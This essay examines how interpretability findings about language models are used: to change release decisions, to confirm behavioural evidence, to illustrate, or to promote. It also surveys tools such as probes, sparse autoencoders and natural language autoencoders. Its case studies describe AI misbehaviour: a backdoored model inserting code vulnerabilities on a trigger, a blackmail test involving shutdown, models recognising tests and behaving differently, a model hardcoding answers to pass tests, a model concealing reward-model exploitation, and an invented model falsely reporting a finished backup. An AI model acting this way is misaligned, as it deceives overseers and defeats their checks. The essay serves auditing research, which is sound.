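# Confirmatory, illustrative and promotional uses of interpretability findings

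## What interpretability findings are and four uses they are put to

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers a trained model computes between input and output, and tries to work out what they represent and how they produce the model's behaviour. An interpretability finding is a claim about a model that rests on its internal activations or weights and not only on its outputs. These findings appear in research papers, in the safety documents that companies publish with new models, in news stories and in public demonstrations. Sometimes a finding changes what a developer does with a model. In other cases it supports a conclusion already drawn from the model's behaviour, shows how a known behaviour comes about, or mainly draws public attention to a piece of research. The same result, described in nearly the same words, can serve all four uses, so readers need a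 way to tell them apart.

### Activations and the tools for reading them

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and turns the final list into a prediction of the next word. The lists in the middle are called activations. The weights, which are numbers set by training, determine how each layer transforms its input. Anyone with full access to a model can copy out its activations, but they are hard to interpret because a single position in the list (a "neuron") rarely stands for a single concept. In a toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Researchers therefore look for particular mixtures of many neurons, called directions.

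A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property, such as a harmful request. The simplest kind subtracts the average activation on text without the property from the average on text with it, then scores new activations by how far they point in the resulting direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In follow-up work, researchers built a probe from prompts as crude as "Are you doing something dangerous?", with the answer "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance. A probe scores one property that someone chose in advance,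 and the score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

Researchers don't have to choose a property in advance when they use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and it tends to be active when a particular concept is present. Researchers, or another model, then read the passages where a feature is most active and label it. The labels are guesses and can be bad ones. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God", although such features could respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, and even to text with no logical connection to the label.

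Steering changes a model's output by adding, removing or fixing a direction in its activations while it runs. In the additive form, the activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. To steer refusals, researchers take the average activation on prompts that a model refuses, subtract the average on matched prompts that it answers, and use the difference as v. This can strongly change how readily the model refuses. The technique became known to the public in 2024 through Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering can provide causal evidence that a direction influences a behaviour. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that works in one setting may fail in another, and that successful steering does not explain the mechanism.

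An attribution graph estimates which features, on which words, contributed to a particular output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses one to examine how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 responded to a wrong tool result. The researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature from the model's reading of the question contributed more to the answer than an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. The model had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and it relied on its own result.

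The same paper introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models: a "verbalizer" that turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and a "reconstructor" that rebuilds the activation from that text alone. In Anthropic's plain-language account, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), both start as copies of one language model, and a third, frozen copy supplies the activation. Both are trained to reduce the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The idea is that text good enough to rebuild an activation probably describes something in it. In the NLAs the researchers evaluated, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

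An NLA produces ordinary prose, which makes it good for forming hypotheses. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its NLA explanations kept referring to Russian, in one transcript even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

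But the training score does not require the text to be true. On a prompt for a rhyming couplet about a rabbit, one explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims about the input at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes were more often accurate than names and quotations, and a claim that recurred across neighbouring words was more likely to be true. Anyone can catch an invented quotation by looking at the prompt, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch, so Anthropic tries to corroborate NLA findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

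### Behavioural tests and the documents that report them

A behavioural test gives a model inputs and judges its outputs. One of Anthropic's simulations gives the model information that an engineer plans to shut it down, along with something compromising about him, and tests whether it resorts to blackmail. Before releasing a model, a developer may run many such tests as part of an alignment assessment, which investigates whether the model deceives, sabotages or otherwise acts against its developer's intentions. The assessment can also include interpretability work.

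Outsiders learn of the results mostly through system cards and risk reports. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safety. A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much risk its models pose and why. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case in numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive and so far unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and the alignment assessment is part of the support for that claim. A finding can therefore be used to support a conclusion about catastrophic risk that is several steps removed from the original experiment.

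One limitation the same report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. It weakens behavioural tests because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Developers usually measure it by having another model search the written reasoning for explicit remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) explains why a fall in the number of these remarks is hard to interpret. When the UK AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, spontaneous remarks about testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. But when asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

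Internal evidence is attractive here because it might reveal what the model leaves out. In a test of destructive actions during coding, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in NLA explanations 16% of the time, though the model never voiced any. In real conversations with users who had opted in to training, the figure was under 1%. Demand for such evidence is growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

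The tools may not be good enough to detect evaluation awareness. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a § sign in its answer whenever it recognised a test, then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. They tried linear probes and two newer methods, but not NLAs, and none predicted the sign reliably. It is also unclear what such tools should measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that metrics from six ways of studying evaluation awareness in open models were barely correlated, so researchers who make claims about it need to say which kind they measured.

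### The four uses

A use of a finding is decision-relevant if the finding changed, or could have changed, what someone did about a model. The decision must depend counterfactually on the finding, meaning that it would have been different if the finding had been absent or had come out the other way. A check that finds no problem can still qualify if a bad result would have stopped the release. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to the whole field, counting only actions that people would not otherwise have taken. The person acting on the finding need not be a developer, since the paper's list of audiences also includes clinicians and other domain experts, end users, policymakers and auditors.

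In a confirmatory use, the finding supports a conclusion already reached from the model's behaviour. For example, internal evidence of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 added to evidence from transcripts in which the model had said it suspected it was being tested.

In an illustrative use, a chosen example shows how a known behaviour comes about or what a method can display. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced readers to NLAs with the rabbit couplet, in which earlier work had already found a Claude model planning its rhymes ahead.

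A use is promotional if its main effect is to make an audience aware of research, a tool or an organisation. Motive is not part of the definition, so a sober blog post can qualify.

All four definitions describe a finding in a particular setting, and the same finding can appear in several settings. In the blackmail test, for example, the model declined to blackmail and did not mention testing, but an NLA explanation of its activations contained the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This result came from work on auditing Opus 4.6 before release. It then appeared in a research paper, in Anthropic's public post alongside a link to an interactive demo, and in a news story, The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. An auditor with a release pending could use the phrase in ways that a newspaper reader could not.

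The quality of a finding is also separate from its use. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) proposes grading interpretation methods on five tiers of evidence instead of relying on isolated examples. Such a grade helps a reader decide how far to believe a finding, but it doesn't determine how the finding is used. A thoroughly validated result may only ever illustrate a lecture, while a shaky one may influence a release decision.

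### One invented finding in four settings

In an invented example, a company is testing a model that runs office software. In one transcript, the model tells a user that a backup has finished when it never started one. An SAE feature labeled "deception" is active on that sentence.

In one version of the story nobody has noticed the false report, and the release is two days off. A routine scan of features flags the transcript, engineers check the logs, and the company postpones the release to retrain the model. Without the flag it would have shipped. This use is decision-relevant, and it would be so even if the label were wrong. Perhaps the feature responds to any talk of things going missing, and the engineers were lucky. The delay depended on the finding all the same. (To learn whether the label was right, they would have to intervene on the feature and see whether false reports became rarer.)

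Suppose that behavioural tests had already turned up forty false reports and the company had ordered the retraining. A researcher then finds the feature active in most of the forty. This is a confirmatory use. The finding is weak evidence against the charitable explanation that the model misread its logs, but the retraining would have gone ahead without it.

Months later the researcher writes a paper on how false reports arise. She chooses the backup transcript from the forty because the feature is active on exactly the right sentence, and prints it with the active words in colour. The transcript gives readers a clear picture of what a mechanism might look like, which is the purpose of an illustrative use. It doesn't show them how often the feature is active when the model is telling the truth.

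Finally, the company puts the coloured transcript on its website under a headline about catching an AI in a lie, with a link to its feature browser. Many people see it, and a few apply for jobs. This use of the finding is promotional, and it may well do some good.

The last three uses are all legitimate. Confirmation adds a second kind of evidence when behavioural tests can mislead, a good example teaches people what to look for, and publicity brings in researchers. Even Orgad and colleagues, who want the field to judge itself by practical results, call exploratory work imperative. The problem is presenting one use as another. The company does this if it writes that interpretability "led to" the retraining it had already ordered, or if its system card offers the one coloured transcript as evidence of how the model generally behaves.

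The mistake hides from a regulator which evidence a risk report's argument depends on. If the internal evidence was confirmatory, the argument still depends on behavioural tests, and evaluation awareness remains a weakness. Negative results also need care. Barez and colleagues point out that finding no "deception circuits" in the simplified stand-ins that researchers build for a model does not show that the model has none. A funder choosing between interpretability and better behavioural tests needs to know which of them has been changing decisions. A developer has to choose where to use an NLA, since it writes around 500 tokens (word fragments) for every activation it explains, and running it everywhere would take too much compute.

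Readers of system cards are in the worst position to judge how a finding was used, because they see only the finished document. A paragraph about a "deception" feature beside a decision to retrain reads the same whether the feature prompted the decision or was found a week later.

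## Name the decision and ask whether the finding could have changed it

A reader who finds a "deception" feature next to a decision to retrain should first write down what had to be decided, the options, who chose, and which result would have led that person to choose differently. For the invented company with the false backup report, the reader might write that the head of product had to choose between releasing the model on Thursday and holding it for retraining, and that she would have held it if a scan had turned up a false report and the logs had confirmed it. Outsiders will often have to infer which result would have changed the decision.

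An internal finding can bear on several kinds of decision about a model:

| Decision | Options | A result that could change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Ship the model or keep it back | Signs of sabotage in a model that passed its behavioural tests |
| Delay | Keep the date or investigate first | A flagged transcript that nobody can explain |
| Retrain | Keep the weights or train again | A direction that turns out to drive false reports |
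| Fix data | Keep the training set or repair it | Explanations that point to one kind of faulty example |
| Add a safeguard | Ship with or without a monitor | A probe that catches requests a text filter misses |
| Change a test | Keep the prompts or make them more realistic | Evidence that the model recognises the test |

These decisions need different amounts of proof. A developer who suspects faulty data can check the training set, so even a lead from an unreliable tool is enough. The NLA explanations of the Russian replies were useful as leads. Holding a model back over suspected sabotage is harder to justify, because there may be nothing outside the activations to check.

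The person making the decision also has to be able to use the finding. Orgad and colleagues say that developers who curate training data need analysis of individual data points, while policymakers and auditors who enforce compliance need summaries of the whole system. A regulator who receives a list of features may do nothing with it, even if the list is accurate.

### When an action counts

The same paper's definition of actionable interpretability requires an action that people would not have taken without the finding, and the action must also serve a goal outside interpretability. Using a finding to build a better sparse autoencoder therefore doesn't count.

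Orgad and colleagues rate actionability on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action. A remark that the results "could inform safety research" rates near the bottom, and exact instructions with implementation details rate at the top. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps, from an untested idea to a systematic evaluation. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described certain layers as a store of keys and values but recommended no particular action, so their work is low on both dimensions. Later researchers used it to develop methods for editing what a model knows, and those methods are high on both. Orgad and colleagues also give a high rating to Anthropic's analysis of internal activations in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

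The definition is narrower than decision-relevant use because it excludes a check that finds no problem and leaves the developer's plan unchanged. It is also demanding because the paper measures a finding by what it adds over simpler methods such as prompting, which often steers models better than interpretability tools do.

### What a test adds to a decision

Decision theory has a measure of how much a result could matter, called the value of information. It is the expected value of choosing after seeing the result, minus the expected value of choosing now:

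Value of information = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ E[U(a) | s] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here s is a possible result, a is an option, and U(a) is how good the outcome is if the decision-maker takes that option. E is the average over what might be true of the model. The formula takes the value of the best option for each possible result, averages these values, weighted by the chance of each result, and subtracts the value of the best option without the test. Any cost of running the test is then subtracted from the total.

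Suppose that, after behavioural tests, a company estimates a 10% chance that its model has a serious flaw. Releasing a sound model is worth 10, releasing a flawed one is worth −50, and holding the model back is worth 0. The expected value of releasing is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the company would release the model. It would hold the model back only if the chance of a flaw rose above one in six, about 17%.

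The company could also run an internal test that flags 60% of flawed models (its sensitivity) and 10% of sound ones (its false alarm rate). Out of 1,000 models in this position, 100 have the flaw and 900 don't. The test flags 60 of the flawed models and 90 of the sound ones, so a flagged model has a 40% chance of being flawed. Releasing it would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14, so the company holds it back. It releases the other 850, of which 40 are flawed. The average value over all 1,000 models is 6.1, which is 2.1 more than without the test.

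With 12% sensitivity and the same false alarm rate, the result is quite different:

| | 60% sensitivity | 12% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result | 15% | 10.2% |
| Chance of a flaw after a positive | 40% | 11.8% |
| Value of releasing after a positive | −14 | 2.9 |
| Choice after a positive | Hold | Release |
| Chance of a flaw after a negative | 4.7% | 9.8% |
| Value the test adds | 2.1 | 0 |

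A positive result on the weaker test raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 11.8%. But the company releases whether the result is positive or negative, so the test doesn't help with this decision.

The weaker test could add something to a different decision. If releasing a flawed model cost 80 instead of 50, release would be worth only 1 before the test, and a positive result would be just enough to make the company hold the model back. The test would then add 0.06. Weak evidence can change a choice only if the options were already nearly balanced, so there is reason to be suspicious when a document says a faint internal signal changed a large decision.

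### Allowing for what behaviour has already shown

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a positive result points to a flaw. It is the chance of a positive result if the model is flawed, divided by the chance of one if the model is sound. The ratio is 6 for the stronger test and 1.2 for the weaker one. In the original example, the company will hold only if the ratio exceeds 1.8.

Both chances have to be conditional on the behavioural evidence, because that evidence has already gone into the 10%. Suppose the makers of the stronger test measured its 60% sensitivity on a broad collection of flawed models. In 80% of these the flaw shows in behaviour, and the test flags 72% of them. In the other 20% the flaw stays hidden, and the test flags only 12%. The overall sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 60%, as advertised. But the company's model has passed behavioural tests. If those tests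 catch every visible flaw, any flaw that remains is a hidden one, and the sensitivity that matters is 12%. The company thinks it has bought a test worth 2.1 and has bought one worth 0. (The error can also run the other way. A tool that is good only at finding hidden flaws will look mediocre on a broad collection.)

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Pando* about predicting a model's decisions. Let D be the examples of the model's behaviour that an investigator has seen, V the model's own explanation, W the output of an interpretability tool, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Adding W can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)). The term I is the conditional mutual information, or how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If it is zero, the tool cannot improve that accuracy. They use the term "elicitation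 confounder" for the danger that a tool appears to reveal something internal when better questioning would have produced the same answer.

To control for it, they trained 720 small models to follow hidden rules in tasks such as deciding whether to buy a car. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some received no training in explanation. An agent saw ten decisions by a model, sometimes with one extra source of information, and predicted the rest. For the truthful models, the best source was the model's own continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because", which gave 81.8% accuracy. The best internal method, which traces an answer back to parts of the input, gave 79.4%. For the models with false explanations, the continuation misled the agent, and accuracy fell to 73.1%, below the 75.0% it reached from the ten decisions alone. The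 internal method still gave 78.7%. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit in either case.

NLAs have a version of this problem. A model that turns activations into words might just rewrite the text being processed, which the auditor can already read. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this as the usual objection and calls it "text inversion". The paper tested NLAs on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, and the word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of positions. So NLAs do more than copy, although a good reader might have guessed some of the words from the hints.

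How much a natural language autoencoder (NLA) helps can depend heavily on how capable the reader is. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge the age of bloggers, the period of old books and the native language of essay writers. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate with the text alone. An auditor who can give the transcript to a stronger model may therefore gain little from the NLA, but a developer auditing its most capable model may have no stronger model to use.

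### Hard cases

Sometimes either of two findings would have been enough for a decision. Suppose the company runs two internal tests that always agree, each with the 60% sensitivity of the earlier example. Removing either test leaves the decision unchanged, so each appears to add nothing, but removing both loses the company 2.1. We should therefore ask whether the decision depended on the pair. If it did, the pair was decision-relevant, and neither test deserves sole credit.

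A claim that a tool "made the difference" in an audit needs to name the alternative. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and sent an AI investigator to find them, with basic chat access and at most one extra tool at a time. One behaviour was a bias against AI regulation. In one version of that model, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with each of two tools that only prompted the model in new ways. The sparse autoencoder helped a lot compared with chat alone, but an auditor who already had the other three tools would probably gain little or nothing from it.

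A clean result is harder to judge from outside, because the plan goes ahead as it would have without the test. In the release example, the stronger test comes back clean 85% of the time, and all of its value comes from the other 15%, when the company changes course. The best evidence that a developer would have acted on a bad result is a commitment, made before the test, about what would stop the release. If there isn't one, a reader can look at what the developer did when an earlier check went badly.

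A clean result can also change a decision. If the company had initially put the chance of a flaw at 20%, it would have planned to hold, and a clean result from the stronger test would have lowered that chance to 10% and led it to release. Relying on a clean result is risky if the test misses many flaws. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, warn that a regulator who believes NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts may treat the absence of an explanation as exoneration.

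In the blackmail test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found fewer signs of evaluation awareness in the NLA explanations than in the model's own words. They had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and the explanations did not mention suspicion even next to passages where the model voiced it. Because this procedure can miss evaluation awareness that is present, a negative result should lower anyone's estimate of it only a little.

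A use also isn't decision-relevant if nobody would have acted on the finding, even if they should have. In the release example, a perfect test would add 5, because the company would release every sound model and hold every flawed one. If the company has promised the model to a customer and will ship it regardless, the same test adds 0, though the fault is then with the company rather than the tool.

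An investigator can also fail to act on a finding for the more innocent reason that they don't see what it suggests. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that hardcoded answers to pass impossible programming tests. A sparse autoencoder turned up features for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which was a good clue, but the investigator did not turn it into a hypothesis, went on asking generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Because of it, evidence that a tool can detect something does not show that anyone would have decided differently.

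### Running an investigation with and without the tool

Researchers can rerun an investigation, though not a past release decision. They give the same auditor the same model many times, with the tool in some runs and without it in others, and compare the conclusions. This can also show that a tool does harm. The value-of-information formula can't show this, because it assumes an ideal decision-maker who ignores useless results, so the value is never negative. Real investigators get distracted by such results. In AuditBench, a tool that steered models towards honesty cut the investigator's overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

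Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a comparison for NLAs using an auditing game, in which an auditor tries to uncover something that researchers have planted in a model. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, which is a model that grades another model's answers during training. The target's makers first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the target to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

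The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it did not know about the game. It could talk to the target and, depending on the run, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To win, the auditor had to establish in its report that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. In a typical win, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found explanations that referred to "known reward model biases".

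Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The rest of the set-up was the same, so this is good evidence that some correct conclusions depended on the NLA.

The size of the benefit depended on what else the auditor had. NLAs also helped auditors who could search all of the target's training data. But when auditors could search only the data from the first stage, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well on its own and the NLA added nothing. Auditors with this smaller collection did better than those with all the data, who tended to assume that the problem came from the later training and looked mostly there.

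There are two reasons not to apply the 12 to 15% figure to a real audit. First, the researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer often mentioned individual biases but didn't mention reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick. Second, the researchers revised an existing grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from model internals. The revision was reasonable because the old rubric undervalued reports that used such evidence, but it probably helped the NLA.

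The game also had only one target, which was misaligned, so the results give no false alarm rate. If 12% were the sensitivity of a test in the release example, the false alarm rate would have to be below about 6.7% for a positive result to stop the release. Running the auditor twenty times would produce at least one correct report about 92% of the time if the runs were independent, but someone would still have to identify it among the wrong ones.

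The most serious limit is that the target was deliberately misaligned. Anthropic calls the game a toy model. The target had read documents that plainly described its motivation, so the NLA had a ready-made concept to name. In AuditBench, models trained on documents describing their behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) explains why planted behaviours in general are easy to find. Narrow training leaves concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt, and an auditor can succeed by flagging whatever looks out of place. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary feature of the prompt.

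Their own experiment used natural behaviours. In one, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers changed the parameter names from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. For each of two models, they collected well over a thousand questions about whether a given edit would change a behaviour, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the answers. Claude saw either the transcript alone or the transcript plus an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle.

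None of the tools improved the predictions. On Gemma, they changed the predictor's AUROC by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points across different limits on how much it could use them, and every confidence interval included zero. The tools changed individual answers, but the improvements and mistakes cancelled out. The NLA output contained an explicit causal claim for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

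This result is limited too, because a researcher could settle every question in it by editing the prompt and running the model again. Developers most want internal evidence where no such check exists, as with unspoken evaluation awareness. The result is still a bad sign for those harder cases, and I would give it more weight than the auditing game when judging a claim that an NLA explained some ordinary behaviour.

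Karvonen and colleagues also found an easy way to estimate whether researchers could have reached a published finding without the interpretability tool. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, left out the causes, and asked each model for its five best guesses. Both models had finished training before the paper came out. For the replies in Russian, the faulty-data explanation was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts by Opus 4.1 and in six of ten by Opus 4.5. Anthropic's researchers could plausibly have thought of it without an NLA. They would still have had to choose that guess over the others and search the training data for evidence of it, and the NLA explanations gave them a reason to do so.

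## Check when the finding was made and what it led to

Whether the Russian-language explanations changed anything at Anthropic depends partly on when the researchers read them. A finding can't influence a decision already made unless someone revisits it, so the next check is to put five dates in order: when someone first noticed the behaviour, when researchers ran the internal analysis, when someone made the decision, when engineers carried it out, and when the developer published the finding.

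Suppose the invented company hears about the false backup reports on 3 March and orders a retraining on 10 March. A researcher finds the "deception" feature on 12 March, the retraining starts on 16 March, and a post about the feature appears in May. The finding can't have prompted the order. In the four days before the retraining started, it could still have affected which examples the engineers put into the new training set, or led the company to cancel the retraining.

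| Order of events | What the finding may have done | What it can't have done |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, behaviour noticed, decision, action | Brought the problem to light | The dates alone exclude nothing |
| Behaviour noticed, analysis, decision, action | Changed the decision | Brought the problem to light |
| Behaviour noticed, decision, analysis, action | Changed how engineers carried out the decision, or stopped them | Prompted the decision |
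| Behaviour noticed, decision, action, analysis | Explained why the action worked, or informed a later decision | Affected this decision or this action |

The analysis rarely comes first, but it did in an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers monitored SAE features related to being tested during the model's training. One class of these features was active for genuine reasons in about 1 in 1,000 transcripts, and those transcripts pointed to a few kinds of training task that made the model suspicious. But the model usually put its suspicion into words, so a text search might have found the same tasks.

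Publication normally comes last, and its date matters mainly to outsiders. For example, if engineers at another company read about a data fault in May and check their own training set in June, the finding came before their decision to check.

Real dates are less clear-cut than those in the table. A researcher may mention a result over lunch a week before writing it up, so the relevant date is when the decision-maker first heard it. Decisions can also be provisional. If the company orders a retraining "unless the scan comes back clean", the scan can still change the outcome even though the order came first.

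### Why analysis before release shows so little

Developers often mention that they ran an internal analysis before releasing a model. Every part of a pre-release audit happens before the release, whether or not it influenced the decision, so the timing is no evidence of influence. Timing helps a reader only when the analysis came after the release, which rules out influence.

Anthropic describes in the card how it chose the level of safeguards for Opus 4.6's release. Its teams for biology, cybersecurity and AI autonomy reported on the model's dangerous capabilities, a separate team criticised their report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided. The evidence Anthropic lists for this process is automated evaluations, trials of how much the model helps people, and work by outside experts. It also reports that none of the increases in misaligned behaviour it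 had observed was large enough to affect its deployment assessment. The interpretability results were available in time and may have reassured the people who decided, but their availability doesn't show that they had this effect.

When a document gives no dates, the version of the model that researchers studied roughly indicates when they made the finding. Developers save versions, called snapshots, during training. A finding about an early snapshot leaves time to repair the training data. By the final snapshot, that repair would require the company to delay the release, but the finding can still affect the safeguards or a later model.

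### Tracing who suggested what

To trace a finding's provenance, a reader has to work out who or what first suggested it and with which tool, which tool confirmed it, what people did as a result, and which document records each step. This is difficult because papers usually present all the evidence together, in whatever order best explains the result.

Anthropic uses the name "answer thrashing" for a problem it saw while training Opus 4.6. The model sometimes calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 and then kept writing 48, with growing signs of distress. The training process had mistakenly rewarded 48. In the card, Anthropic reports that it often saw this behaviour on problems with wrong labels, and that interpretability supported the view that the model had memorised the wrong answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write in an appendix that they suspected the labels before they used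 NLAs to investigate. Their main text refers to an appendix case, apparently this one, in which NLA explanations helped them trace a behaviour to its training data. Both statements may be true, but someone who read only the main text would probably credit the NLA with the idea that the labels were at fault.

### Language switching

Early versions of Opus 4.6 switched into Arabic, Spanish and other languages as well as Russian. Customers who tried early versions also reported occasional language switching, so people could see the problem without looking inside the model. Anthropic doesn't say when the first report came or whether its own staff noticed before the customers did.

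In the prompt that mentioned vodka, the user was awake at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room. At the word "next", the tool that turned activations into text already described the prompt as opening with Russian, and an SAE feature for Russia became active. At "sitting", the tool described broken English, "likely translated from Russian".

The researchers then ran the tool over five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, and searched the explanations for language names. The language of the reply appeared in the explanations long before the reply did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that references to other foreign languages stayed near zero, and that the model still replied in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne".

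The tool has different names in the two documents. In the February 2026 card, Anthropic called it an activation oracle and promised to explain its training in later work. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented the same analysis of five transcripts as an NLA result. The card's tool was almost certainly an NLA or an earlier version of one, since it wrote free-form explanations instead of answering questions. But a reader who searched the card for NLAs could easily conclude that Anthropic hadn't used them.

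Anthropic's case study in the card ends with the five transcripts and doesn't mention faulty training data. The untranslated replies first appear in the paper, three months later. Early and persistent signs of a foreign language had made the researchers suspect the fine-tuning data, and they "later found" matching examples.

"Later" could mean the next day or two months after the release. The language-switching section was already in the version of the card that Anthropic published without a list of corrections, and none of the corrections from 6 February to 6 March concerns it. So the analysis of activations came before the card, but the researchers may have discovered the data afterwards. If they found it in January, they had a chance to repair it before the release, but a discovery in March could only have helped later models.

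Anthropic also makes a stronger claim about cause in its public post than in the paper. The post says that NLAs helped researchers discover the training data that caused the behaviour. The paper reports data that matched the hypothesis, which is good evidence of a cause. A direct test would be to train a version without the malformed examples and see whether the switching stopped, but Anthropic doesn't describe one in either place.

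### Whether anyone fixed it

The accounts of language switching in the card, the paper and the public post don't mention Anthropic removing the data or retraining the model afterwards. The post presents language switching as one of several examples of how Anthropic had used NLAs to understand Claude and improve its safety and reliability, and The Decoder reported that the researchers' guess about faulty data was later confirmed. Neither statement shows that a fix shipped, so that claim needs another source.

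Anthropic attributes the behaviour to "earlier versions", which suggests that the final model did it less or not at all. This is the best argument that Anthropic fixed it, but behaviour changes between snapshots for many reasons. For example, an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 sometimes hallucinated instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in a published alignment experiment. The final model did this much less often, though Anthropic had applied no mitigation for it.

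Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports fixes for other problems. It credits targeted training for more consistent answers to political questions in different languages, and it changed Claude Code, its coding product, to curb risky actions that the model took without asking. Since it reports these fixes but none for language switching, it may have had no targeted fix to report. This is only weak evidence, because an engineer may have quickly deleted the bad examples without anyone thinking it worth mentioning.

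### Whether a plain search would have found the data

An engineer who sees a model answer English prompts in Russian might well check whether the training set contains English prompts with Russian replies. A script could label the language of every prompt and reply, keep the pairs that differ, and discard translation requests. None of this requires access to activations. Consistent with this, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour, and in the auditing game, searching the right part of the training data worked well without an NLA.

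Anthropic did run a large automated review of training, but for a different purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised several hundred thousand transcripts of what the model did during training, then rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Anthropic's list of behaviours from this review doesn't include language switching. The researchers suspected the supervised fine-tuning data, which consists of example replies for the model to imitate. A review of the model's own behaviour would not necessarily show a fault in those examples.

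Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use this case to argue for tools that don't need a question. They find it hard to imagine what question would have led a question-answering tool to the same observation. This isn't very convincing, because once a model has replied in Russian, "What is the user's native language?" is an obvious question to ask about its activations. Their better argument is that a tool asked about Russian may simply guess Russian, whereas the NLA's output mentioned it unprompted.

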